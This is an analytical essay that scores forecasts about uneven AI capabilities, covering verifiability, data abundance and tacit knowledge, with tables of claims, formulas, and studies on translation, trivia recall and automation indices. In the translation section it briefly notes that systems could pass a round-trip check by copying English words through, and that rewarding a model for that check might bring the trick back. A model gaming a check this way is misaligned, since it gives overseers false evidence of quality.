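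A task can also change class after the forecast. Wei points out that people can make a task verifiable by preparing the check in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Sometimes this helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch soccer players makes it easier to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but an answer that isn't on the list still takes work. This complicates scoring, because after AI masters a task that everyone called unverifiable in 2025, it may turn out that somebody built a test for it in 2026. Scorers can handle this by classifying tasks on the day of the forecast and separately recording when somebody builds a new check. The later improvement can then support the explanation, which implies that skill should rise after the check appears and not before.

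The boundary is least clear when the checker is itself a language model. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the patient's allergy" and "recommends a follow-up visit". A model can grade an answer against each criterion, and the total can serve as a reward. In 2025, researchers trained models on such grades, an approach known as rubrics as rewards. Rubric grading is fast, runs at any scale, and produces a continuous score. It is weaker on the other two properties on Wei's list, objective truth and low noise, because experts may disagree about the criteria and the grader may misjudge the answer.

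If rubric grading counts as verification without further conditions, almost nothing is unverifiable. Karpathy has nearly accepted this. In a 2026 interview, transcribed as *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), the investor Stephanie Zhan asked him what AI would be able to automate only in the distant future. He replied that people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, and suggested that a council of language models could judge writing. Five months earlier, he had listed creative work among the tasks where AI lagged. If AI should be strong at whatever people can check, and people can check everything, the explanation no longer predicts weakness at any task.

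A more defensible rule would follow from Wei's low-noise property. A model's grades would count as a check only if someone had shown, before training began, that they agree with expert judgments about as closely as two experts agree with each other. This rule would determine which kinds of writing count as verifiable before anyone knew how well AI performed on them.

OpenAI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad shows how much the explanation's predictions depend on what counts as verifiable. Contestants write proofs, which people usually grade by reading them. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a three-person team reached gold-medal level using reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal verification tools, which are programs that check every step of a proof. This success falls outside the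 tasks the explanation favors if "verifiable" requires a check as dependable as automated software tests, but within them if a weaker reward also counts. Wei's law does not settle the question because it treats verifiability as a matter of degree and gives no unit for measuring it.

By December 2025, the version of the post on Wei's site used "verifier's rule" in place of "verifier's law" but kept the central claim and the phrase "in the next few years". The change of noun might suggest that Wei now allows for exceptions, but he names none. This version adds a passage on P = NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one that it can solve quickly. Wei says his rule makes no claim about the time AI would take to solve a problem. In context he means computing time, since his example is that solving a competition problem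 takes far more computation than checking the answer. A scorer therefore cannot tell whether a problem counts as solved if AI needs an enormous amount of computing to solve it.

In the same passage, Wei extends the rule to physical goals, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction or the fastest car shape over a quarter mile, on the explicit condition that people build ways to measure the results quickly and at scale. A chemist could test this by building such a measuring system and seeing whether AI then finds better catalysts.

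### From one cause to four

Karpathy changed his account in spring 2026. In a talk at Sequoia Capital's annual conference, dated April 20 in the firm's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), he said that leading models wrongly advised walking when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash the car. He found it hard to believe that a system that could rework 100,000 lines of code would give this answer.

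The car wash question has a correct answer that anyone can check, so verifiability alone does not explain the failure. Karpathy therefore added a second cause, saying the pattern seems to be "some kind of combination" of a task being verifiable and the labs caring about it. AI companies could probably build training for many verifiable tasks that they leave out because the skill isn't useful enough. In a post on X ten days later, Karpathy (2026) described the second cause as economic, with companies choosing tasks for reinforcement learning based on expected revenue. He added that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the account.

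A longer formula also circulates under his name:

$$\text{capability spike} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

The four-part product appears in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). Karpathy explains there that a language model wrote the summary from the recording and his earlier posts, and that he read it and found no glaring mistakes. On stage he named two causes and did not multiply them. Because the product is the model's paraphrase, a scorer should not treat it as his considered forecast.

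The formula sounds more precise than the original claim but rules out less. Write $C$ for a model's capability at a task and $V$ for the task's verifiability. If verifiability were the only cause, then for any two tasks

$$V_1 > V_2 \;\Rightarrow\; C_1 > C_2$$

and a single pair of tasks in the wrong order would be a counterexample. The car wash question is such a case, since models do worse on it than on many things that are harder to check. In the four-part version,

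$$C = V \times A \times D \times E$$

where $A$ is training attention, $D$ is data coverage and $E$ is economic value. Suppose the car wash question has high verifiability, $V = 0.9$, and models perform badly, $C = 0.05$. The formula fits if the other three factors multiply to about 0.056, for instance $A = 0.1$, $D = 0.7$ and $E = 0.8$. Since nobody has measured those three, a proponent can always find values that work. For 50 tasks, the formula has to match 50 results and has 150 free numbers to do it with, even if everyone agrees on the verifiability scores.

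If someone measured all four factors beforehand, the product would be stricter than the original, because a low value of any one factor should prevent a spike. In Karpathy's own example, GPT-4 was much better at chess than its predecessor, which he attributes to OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data to its training. But skill at chess is worth little to OpenAI commercially, so the formula would have predicted a small improvement. Karpathy also says revenue decides where companies direct their training, so multiplying attention by economic value partly counts the same cause twice.

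By Lakatos's standard, Karpathy's change is fair if it brings a new prediction, and he offers one. If a task is verifiable but the big companies have neglected it, he says, an outside firm can build its own training environment, run reinforcement learning and get a model that works "pretty well". This is testable and would be new, because under the original account AI should improve at verifiable tasks no matter who builds the models. He told the audience he had a valuable field in mind but declined to name it.

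### Dates from a talk

According to the summary *AI in 2025*, Wei said in a talk to the Stanford AI Club that AI research could be automated by 2027. He thought that repairing plumbing and styling hair would probably remain very hard for AI, and he joked that planning a date night that satisfied his girlfriend was impossible. Sungsoo Kim (2025) posted the talk's description in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025* on October 28, 2025.

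The 2027 date is a weak basis for scoring the prediction. It comes from a secondhand account of the talk, and two other accounts, Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* and *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, leave it out. "By 2027" could mean the start or end of the year, and "could be automated" means only that automation is possible.

Verifiability also may not imply the forecast. The summary places the forecast after several rules of thumb, which are that AI improves fastest on digital tasks, tasks people find easy and tasks with plenty of data. AI research is digital, and a benchmark can score a newly trained model. But training a large model to test one idea can take weeks, which fails Wei's requirement of a check in seconds, and no automatic test can identify which ideas are worth trying. If AI has not automated research by the end of 2027, a proponent could blame these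 slow checks and still hold to the law.

The forecasts about plumbing and hair have the same problem. It is easy to check whether a tap works, but practicing on real pipes is slow, so the plumbing forecast depends mostly on the physical world and on robots.

Founder Collective, a venture capital firm, tries to explain all the rules of thumb by verifiability. It considers translation between the 50 or so most common languages a solved problem, but says translation of Tlingit, an Indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada, is stuck because there are too few examples to check against. The firm is treating a shortage of data as a shortage of checks. A fluent speaker can judge a Tlingit translation as reliably as a French speaker can judge a French one, though far fewer people can do it. If every lack of data counts as a lack of verifiability, no result can distinguish the data explanation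 from the verifiability explanation.

The article *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* reports an idea from the talk that separates the verifiability explanation from the data-abundance explanation. AI usually improves faster at tasks with abundant data, but it can improve at a task with a single clear measure without much human data, because the system generates its own attempts and learns from the scores. Verifiability therefore implies that AI should improve quickly at a task with a good automatic check and almost no recorded examples, while data abundance implies that it should improve slowly.

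Founder Collective also expects a wave of layoffs in 2026, starting with jobs whose output is easy to verify, such as bookkeeping, insurance claims processing and formatting slide decks. Layoffs also depend on interest rates, contracts and whether managers trust the software, so a year without such a wave would not show that AI is bad at bookkeeping.

### Results so far

The verifiability explanation should do best in mathematics, because many answers there are either right or wrong. Dwarkesh notes in *Grant Sanderson* that AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in other fields. Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where each problem has a definite answer, is the kind of result Wei led people to expect.

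Progress within mathematics is uneven too. Epoch AI keeps a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As of September 2026, AI had solved 2 of them (3%) in a run with a fixed budget, or 5 (7%) counting every reported attempt. A forecaster would have to specify beforehand which measure they meant.

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language as reliably as it can check the answer to a Tier 4 problem, so the difference between 98% and 3% has little to do with how easy it is to recognize success. A plainer reason is that mathematicians had solved the Tier 4 problems before posing them, while nobody had solved the Erdős problems. Epoch AI's interviews with mathematicians reflect the same unevenness, and one is titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

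The Erdős results do not refute Wei, because his earliest reasonable deadline is July 2028 and the number of solved problems can only rise. He could also say that most open conjectures lack his fifth property, continuous reward. A model that tries to prove one gets no credit for coming close, so it may never get the first success it could learn from. Averaging over many problems, which Wei suggests for benchmarks, doesn't help someone who wants a particular conjecture settled.

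This defense leads to a prediction that follows from Wei's list, though he did not make it. AI should solve a higher share of the open problems that ask for a construction than of those that ask for a proof. When a problem asks for a larger set of points with a certain property, for example, even a slightly larger set is a measurable improvement, whereas a proof earns nothing until it is complete. A mathematician could sort the 68 problems into these two kinds today, without looking at which ones AI has solved, and count the solutions of each kind every year. AI has solved between two and five so far, too few to show a pattern.

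Evidence that AI lags on tasks nobody can check is harder to get, because someone has to judge the AI's work to show that it is weak, and this makes the task checkable to some degree. The best available evidence comes from tasks that experts can judge, but only slowly and at some expense. In Hong's trial, for example, none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This result fits the verifiability explanation, but it fits the tacit-knowledge and task-horizon explanations equally well.

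### The score and the reply

The table below applies the five-point test to the claims discussed above. Each column allows up to 2 points.

| Claim | Task | Measure | Date | Threshold | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, July 2025: AI will solve any solvable problem with the five properties in the next few years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Karpathy, November 2025: verifiable tasks progress rapidly and many others lag | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
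| Wei's talk, as summarized: AI research could be automated by 2027 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Founder Collective: a wave of layoffs in 2026, starting with easily verified jobs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| The four-part formula | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wei's July 2025 sentence represents the explanation best because it earns 5 points and follows from the explanation. The layoffs forecast has the same total but depends mainly on employers. Wei's sentence gets one point instead of two for its threshold because "any" is strict but nobody can count the solvable problems. It loses a point on the measure because "solved" is ambiguous even in his own example, where it could mean that AI found a smaller hexagon than anyone before or that it proved no smaller one exists.

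The claim is easy to make much sharper. "By July 2028, some model will score at least 93% on Humanity's Sixth Sense without extra tools" would get 9 points. It follows from Wei's law if we assume that at least one company trains on questions of this kind. Wei has not made this prediction, so the result should not count for or against him.

Defenders can reply that this is the wrong test, because the explanation predicts an order, not dates. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, reads Karpathy as believing that AI will eventually automate everything and that verifiability mainly sets the order. That claim can still be wrong, and there would be strong evidence against it if AI became excellent at long-term business strategy while it remained poor at writing code that passes tests. An order is also useful for planning. A company that doesn't know when AI will be able to do its bookkeeping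 may still want to know whether that will happen before AI can negotiate with its suppliers.

This is a good reply, and it holds even without the dates in the table. But it requires a ranking made before the results are known, and neither Wei's post nor Karpathy's essay contains one. Making one would not be hard. Several people who do not know the latest AI scores could rate 20 tasks on Wei's five properties, and a year later someone else could measure how far the best model had moved toward the human level on each. Twenty tasks make 190 pairs. If verifiability has no bearing on progress, the more verifiable task will have gained more in about half of the pairs where the ratings differ. A defender of the explanation who predicted 70% instead of half would be making a sharp prediction. If people already do all 20 tasks, the defender also could not excuse a failure by saying that a task was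 never possible.

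## What the data-abundance explanation predicts

The data-abundance explanation should be easier to put into numbers than verifiability, because anyone with a copy of a model's training text can count how often something appears in it, while rating tasks on Wei's five properties takes judgment. In the imitation stage of training, each word the model predicts shifts its internal settings, or parameters, slightly toward the right answer. A fact that appears on ten thousand pages shifts the parameters ten thousand times, but training on millions of other pages may undo the single shift from a fact that appears on only one.

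### How often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this with trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. They could do this because the developers of some large models had published their training text. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

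People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about obscure facts are not simply harder. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 matching documents the researchers read by hand contained the answer.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every training document that matched any of a sample of questions, and trained the model again from scratch. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model also had less training overall, which probably accounts for a little of the drop.

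Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. Accuracy on these questions rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size, and extending the line to human accuracy gave more than $10^{18}$ parameters. Their introduction puts the figure at $10^{15}$, so the exact number is unreliable. Either figure implied that making models bigger would not solve the problem soon.

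Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and data into one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automatic service checked whether the references were real. Having no access to the training text, they used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best fit was

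$$\text{quality} = \sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10}P + 0.46\,\log_{10}S + c\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of works on the topic, $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Model size alone accounted for 42% of the variation in quality, and the number of works added 18 points. A tenfold larger model adds 1.48 inside the brackets. To get the same gain from data, a topic would need $10^{1.48/0.46}$, or roughly 1,600, times as many published works.

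The effect of scarce data is still large at the extremes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. These results are correlations. One of the researchers also co-founded the checking service, although the other four tested it against human raters without him.

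However, scarce data may not keep a model from storing a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated what a model has stored from what it can recall. They tested storage by giving the model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before a fact, and recall by asking about the fact directly. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the rare group and 84.6% of those from the popular group. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed this gap from 21 points to 12.5.

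If a rare fact is already in the model, its developers may close the gap without any new data. A user can also supply the missing text. When Kandpal and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia paragraph into the question, accuracy no longer fell for rare facts. A forecast about rare knowledge therefore has to specify whether the model may reason at length and whether it may search. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of models with one billion parameters, found that the frequency of facts in the training data did not by itself determine which ones a model learned and forgot.

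All of this evidence concerns facts, and Kandpal and colleagues left open whether skills behave the same way. Predicting when AI will be able to do a plumber's work therefore requires a further argument.

### Data and evolution

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) compares the human brain to a network with 100 trillion parameters, which would fill about 100 terabytes. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, which is too little to specify those parameters, so genes can specify only how the brain is built and how it learns.

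Current AI systems train on far more data than a person takes in, and use at least as much computation as Erdil estimates a brain performs in thirty years. If they learned as efficiently as the brain, they would be better than people at everything. Since they aren't, he infers that the brain has better learning methods for some tasks. Evolution had time to refine those methods for old skills that mattered to survival, such as seeing and moving. AI has less of a disadvantage on newer skills and can make up the difference with more data. Erdil concludes that AI will automate a task earlier if evolution has done little to optimize people for it and AI can train on many more examples than a person could see in a lifetime.

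He expects the early tasks to include abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, substantial parts of senior management, and art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and digital images. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to come later because it needs dexterity. He doesn't think working in person is enough to put a job in the late group, since some in-person workers, such as teachers and pharmacists, don't need complex physical skills.

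Evolutionary pressure is hard to observe, so Erdil proposes using the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training as a proxy. A wide gap suggests that evolution has done little to improve the skill, and that AI will do the task sooner. A reader of the forum copy objected that Olympic gymnasts are also far better than everyone else. Another replied that walking is an ancient skill but gymnastics is not, and that a person walking a marathon takes only about 4.5 times as long as the record holder. An average chess player given 4.5 times as long as a champion would still not win.

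The reply defends the theory but makes the proxy less useful, because someone now has to decide which skills are ancient before measuring the gap. Surgery raises the same difficulty. If equally trained surgeons turned out to differ widely in their results, the proxy would place surgery early, but Erdil places it late.

His list also depends on more than data. He thinks software and art have abundant data but research does not, which he calls its only roadblock. Management, he says, is likely to have particularly severe shortages. A forecast based on data alone would have put research and management late. He puts research early because it is new in evolutionary terms, so Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 supports his combined theory but not data abundance by itself.

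Erdil says that a combination of paid human data and synthetic (computer-generated) data can "probably" get around the shortage of data in research. This may well be right, but it weakens the claim. If developers can fill a gap whenever they try, a shortage of data no longer implies that AI will lag, and because Erdil says only "probably", a failure to fill the gap would not contradict the essay either. The essay gives no dates or thresholds, though Erdil separately published numerical forecasts for the end of 2025.

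### Nineteen thousand tasks

The economist Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's argument into scores for the whole US labor market. He took about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had three AI models rate each one 0, 1 or 2 on four factors: how much performance varies among trained workers, how much digital data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and how large an advantage the human brain has. A 2 always means the task is easier to automate. For data abundance, he gave the models debugging software as an example of a 2 and adjusting industrial machinery by feel and sound as a 0.

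He averaged the four ratings for each task, then averaged the tasks in each occupation, counting core tasks twice. Suppose an occupation has one core task with ratings of 2, 2, 1 and 2, which average 1.75, and one minor task that averages 0.5. Its exposure is $(2 \times 1.75 + 0.5)/3$, or 1.33 out of 2.

| | Highest exposure | Lowest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers | Riggers, power-line installers, rock splitters |
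| Job categories | Management, STEM, sciences | Maintenance, agriculture, construction |

Schaal's overall index has a correlation of 0.72 with a 2024 index by Eloundou and colleagues, for which GPT-4 and human raters judged whether language models could halve the time a task takes. He considers this a validation of using AI models as raters, but the two sets of ratings could agree without either one matching what AI later does. His index also correlates negatively with three indices from before large language models, so either the older indices or the newer ones have the order badly wrong.

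The ratings may partly reflect the instructions, which used plumbing repair as an example of a task where the human brain has a large advantage. Erdil had already put plumbing late. Schaal acknowledges the risk of anchoring but doubts that it explains most of the pattern. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated only about 60% of the tasks and gave high exposure ratings to almost any job with "technician" in its name.

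For a forecaster, the larger problem is that Schaal ranks tasks without predicting when any of them will be automated. He wants to measure how automatable a task is in principle, and hopes the ranking will outlast indices based on current models. Others could test the ranking by comparing pairs of tasks, as with a ranking by verifiability. They could also test data abundance alone, because Schaal published separate ratings for each factor.

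### A test with languages

Translation is a better test because researchers can count the data instead of asking a model to guess it. If they rank languages by how much digital text each has, the explanation predicts that translation quality will follow the same order.

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, did almost exactly this at the translation company RWS. They measured data by each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. More than 50 models translated the same English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sample of 300 translations, the judges' average scores had a 0.78 correlation with those of three professional linguists.

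| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | about 0.74 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Over all 29 languages, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a strong result for an explanation based on a single number per language. The correlation also held both within and outside the Indo-European family, so kinship between languages does not account for it.

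Maltese is the clearest exception. A straight line from Quechua to German, with the shares on a logarithmic scale, would put Maltese at about 0.37, half its actual score. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official language of the European Union, which has produced many carefully translated documents. That explanation is reasonable, and it also shows that the amount of web text is not quite the right count. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) used the number of documents that exist in translation, and found that quality rose with it across 1,560 languages, but some languages with fewer than 1,000 such documents did just as well as those with many more. *BYOL* (2026) instead ranks languages by total words, from a lowest tier of fewer than 5 million to a highest tier of more than 100 billion. A forecaster has to choose among these counts before seeing the scores, because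 choosing afterward would make it easy to explain any exception.

Other recent results are mixed. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) also tests models by having them translate out of English and back. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on languages with plenty of data and below 50 on those with little. Translators consider a score of 80 good enough to use. But *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) reports that four leading models preserved the meaning of medical text as well in languages with little data as in those with plenty, although their wording matched professional translations less closely.

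These findings may be compatible. The M-GATE scores average over many models, including weak ones, and use sentences chosen to be hard, often because part of the meaning is only implied. Medical text tends to state its meaning explicitly. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) offers similar evidence at the level of single words. Commercial models averaged 95.2 out of 100 when translating explanatory passages by the ancient physician Galen, and the rarity of a term in surviving Greek texts helped flag where serious errors were likely.

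Commercial effort could also produce much of the M-GATE pattern, because companies work hardest on languages with many customers, which also tend to have a lot of text. Burkert and colleagues note that Korean and Arabic have smaller shares of Common Crawl than Czech and Indonesian, yet receive dedicated work from every major lab. If models translate Korean and Arabic better than Czech and Indonesian, commercial effort probably explains some of the pattern that the correlation would suggest is due to data.

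The penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking with successive model releases, and this is the finding that fits the data-abundance explanation least well. The explanation predicts which languages will be worse at any given time, but it predicts a narrowing gap only if developers are finding new text. The formula from Smith and colleagues implies that larger models could also narrow the gap. Training that uses no human examples could narrow it too.

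### Data that a system makes for itself

The best-known case of such training is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It received the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games. It began with random moves, played against itself and learned from the results, and within a day it could beat the strongest existing program in each game. If a shortage of human examples held AI back, AlphaZero should have been weak.

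AlphaZero's millions of self-play games were useful data because the rules determined who had won each one. A defender of the data-abundance explanation can count those games as abundant data, but a computer can generate unlimited examples of anything, including bad poems and false proofs, so by that standard no task is ever short of data. Self-play works where such a score exists, and a clear score that is easy to compute is what matters under the verifiability explanation. A better defense is to concede these cases and apply the data-abundance explanation only to tasks without a score. Wei's talk, as summarized, made the same distinction.

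Synthetic data for translation makes the data-abundance and verifiability explanations harder to tell apart. A model that writes poor Quechua can generate a billion sentences of it, but training on them will not help unless something picks out the good ones. A round-trip check could do this by translating English into Quechua and back, then comparing the two English versions, which requires no Quechua. Skorobogat and colleagues recall that older translation systems could pass this check by copying the English words through unchanged. They think modern systems lack this flaw, though a developer who rewarded a model for passing the check might bring it back. If scores in low-resource languages such as Quechua rise through such training without new human-written text, the result will favor the verifiability explanation.

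Erdil's other remedy, paying people to write examples, makes the amount of data depend on a company's budget. Data abundance then becomes a step in the commercial-effort explanation instead of a rival to it. Data abundance alone predicts only that AI will lag on tasks that nobody can score automatically and nobody is paying to document. The scores for Fijian and Guarani fit that prediction, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell.

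### The score

| Claim | Task | Measure | Date | Threshold | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues, 2022: matching people on rare facts would take a BLOOM model with over $10^{18}$ parameters | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Erdil, December 2024: research reasoning, software, art and parts of management before mechanics, plumbing and surgery | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Schaal, October 2025: the ranking of 19,000 tasks | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

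The claim by Kandpal and colleagues gets the most points, but it covers only factual recall and gets none for a date because it ties accuracy to model size rather than time. It now looks too pessimistic, since Gemini 3 Pro has stored nearly all the rare facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, although their questions differed from Kandpal's and Google has not disclosed the model's size. Erdil's prediction gets no points for its measure because "partially or fully automated" fits almost any outcome.

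Schaal's ranking represents the explanation best because it covers the whole range of work. Only one of his four factors is data, so the explanation predicts only the ranking by that factor, which also gets 4 points. Wei's sentence about verifiable tasks gets 5.

The language results allow a sharper claim. "Models released between October 2026 and October 2027 will average below 0.45 on M-GATE translation into Fijian, Quechua and Guarani, unless their developers add text in those languages" would get 8 points. It loses one for the task, because Burkert and colleagues keep the test sentences private, and one for risk, because scores near 0.30 have far to rise, even though the gap between languages is narrowing. The claim should cover only models whose developers publish their training text, as BLOOM's did. With any other model, a defender of the explanation could attribute a high score to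 Quechua text that the company had secretly bought.

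## What the tacit-knowledge explanation predicts

A company that wants its AI to translate better into Quechua can pay people to write more Quechua. According to the tacit-knowledge explanation, companies cannot improve some other skills this way, because the people who have them cannot put them into words. Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example was recognizing a face. People can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers, but few can say which features they recognized.

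### What Autor expected of machine learning

David Autor applied this remark to automation in his 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. He argued that people can't write a conventional program for a task if nobody can state its rules. This would explain why computers took over so much bookkeeping but did little to automate persuading a client or cleaning a hotel room.

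Autor described two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, for example by laying out a warehouse to suit robots, or they can use machine learning, in which a program infers the unstated rules from many examples. He found machine learning uncannily accurate at times but usually only so-so. Some researchers told him that more data and computing power would fix this, while others expected programs to get typical cases right and miss the exceptions that matter most.

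Autor was right about the direction, and progress has gone further than his tone suggested. Phones now recognize faces, which was Polanyi's own example, although nobody wrote out the rules. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes language models that study experts' decisions, infer how the experts make them, and write out the steps for novices. Autor's doubts have also held up, since "uncannily accurate at times" is a fair description of jagged capability. But he gave no date or measure, so nobody can score the forecast. Eight years later, the subtitle of his *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022) ended with the words "Vast Uncertainty".

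Machine learning gets around the paradox only where people have left a record of what they do, such as labeled photographs or a file of past decisions. This allows two explanations of AI's remaining weaknesses, which people often treat as one.

### Unrecorded know-how and learning on the job

In the unrecorded-knowledge version, no model has seen certain know-how because nobody has captured it in any form. In the on-the-job version, a model stops learning when its training ends, so it cannot pick up what a new employee learns in the first six months. Filming plumbers or logging insurance underwriters' decisions would help with unrecorded know-how, but it would not help a model learn what a particular boss likes, because that knowledge forms only as the two work together.

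A failure in programming, where AI is otherwise strong, illustrates the unrecorded-knowledge version. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent, a program that carries out many-step jobs unsupervised, whose code had to respect an agreement between separate parts of a software system. The agreement wasn't in the agent's instructions or in the code it relied on. The agent finished "with full confidence", and its code failed every test. A new programmer might have missed the agreement too, but would probably have asked a colleague about it. The agent had no sign that anything was missing, so it didn't know what to look for.

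*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. It sorts social scientists' tasks by how far explicit steps can capture them. Searching the literature ranks high, while coming up with a theory or sensing which questions in a subfield are still open ranks low. It concludes that AI systems "have no access to the tacit dimension". AI face recognition contradicts this, unless "access" means something other than being able to do the task.

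Philosophers argue about that other meaning. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts that Hubert Dreyfus expected AI built on explicit symbols to fail, because he thought skilled performance depends on having a body and being in a situation. Budding argues that language models can hold tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, though Davies denied that neural networks could. This dispute is about how to describe a model's internal structure. Both sides could agree on every test score, so a forecaster can ignore it.

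### Patel's dated odds

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) argues for the on-the-job version. Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce his podcast. The tools cleaned up automatic transcripts, picked clips to post and helped draft essays. These are short, self-contained language tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them.

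His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, such as what the audience responded to and what excited him. A model could also improve within a session, and its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten several paragraphs of a draft, but the next session started from nothing. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. He doubts that better notes would help much outside programming. Even in programming, he saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of earlier work had left out the reason for the change.

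The essay attaches dates to several claims. By October 2026 none of them had come due.

| Claim, June 2025 | Patel's odds | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that can "go do my taxes" reliably, as two Anthropic researchers had forecast on his show | He would "bet against" it, without a number | End of 2026 |
| AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week | "50/50 bet" | 2028 |
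| In every kind of office job, AI picks up the work "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | "50/50 bet" | 2032 |
| If AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away | None | Never, since progress continued |

Patel's tax forecasts rest mostly on causes other than models' failure to learn on the job. He expects slow progress because an agent must work for about two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, few recordings exist of people using computers, and a model gets little feedback per attempt. Those reasons belong to the verifiability, data-abundance and task-horizon explanations. If an agent files a company's taxes perfectly in 2027, Patel could still hold that models do not learn on the job. Only the 2032 forecast depends on that claim.

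A 50% forecast also can't beat the Brier baseline, so its information lies in the date. That date is a median, usually scored by its distance from the true value, so Patel's becomes useful when compared with someone else's. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied under the essay with 50% by the end of 2028 for the same ability, arguing that AI programmers would speed up the research. If Patel's date means the end of 2032, the halfway point is the end of 2030. The *AI 2027* writer's forecast scores better if human-like learning arrives before then, and Patel's scores better if it arrives later. Karpathy is even more pessimistic about AI that could do the work of an employee or intern. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison quotes him in October 2025 saying that current agents "of course" cannot, and that what people had called the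 year of agents would more likely take a decade.

In another reply, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned the diagnosis. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but it is improving at both. He also thinks that some extra training on Patel's own material would probably fix AI's problems with the podcast tasks, but that companies don't sell this as an easy product. If so, Patel's frustration in 2025 partly reflects how much effort companies had put into such a product.

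Patel returned to the subject in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observing that companies were building particular skills into their models by training on outcomes they could check. He says this approach would be "doomed" if a human-like learner were close. The companies' choice is reasonable but weak evidence that one is not close, since a company unsure of the timing would pay for both skill training and research on a human-like learner.

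### When success changes the definition

Recognizing faces and playing the board game Go no longer look like good examples of tacit knowledge, although Go professionals long explained their best moves by intuition. If people stop calling a skill tacit once AI learns it, perhaps by saying that it had rules all along and the machine found them, then "AI cannot do what is tacit" will stay true whatever AI learns.

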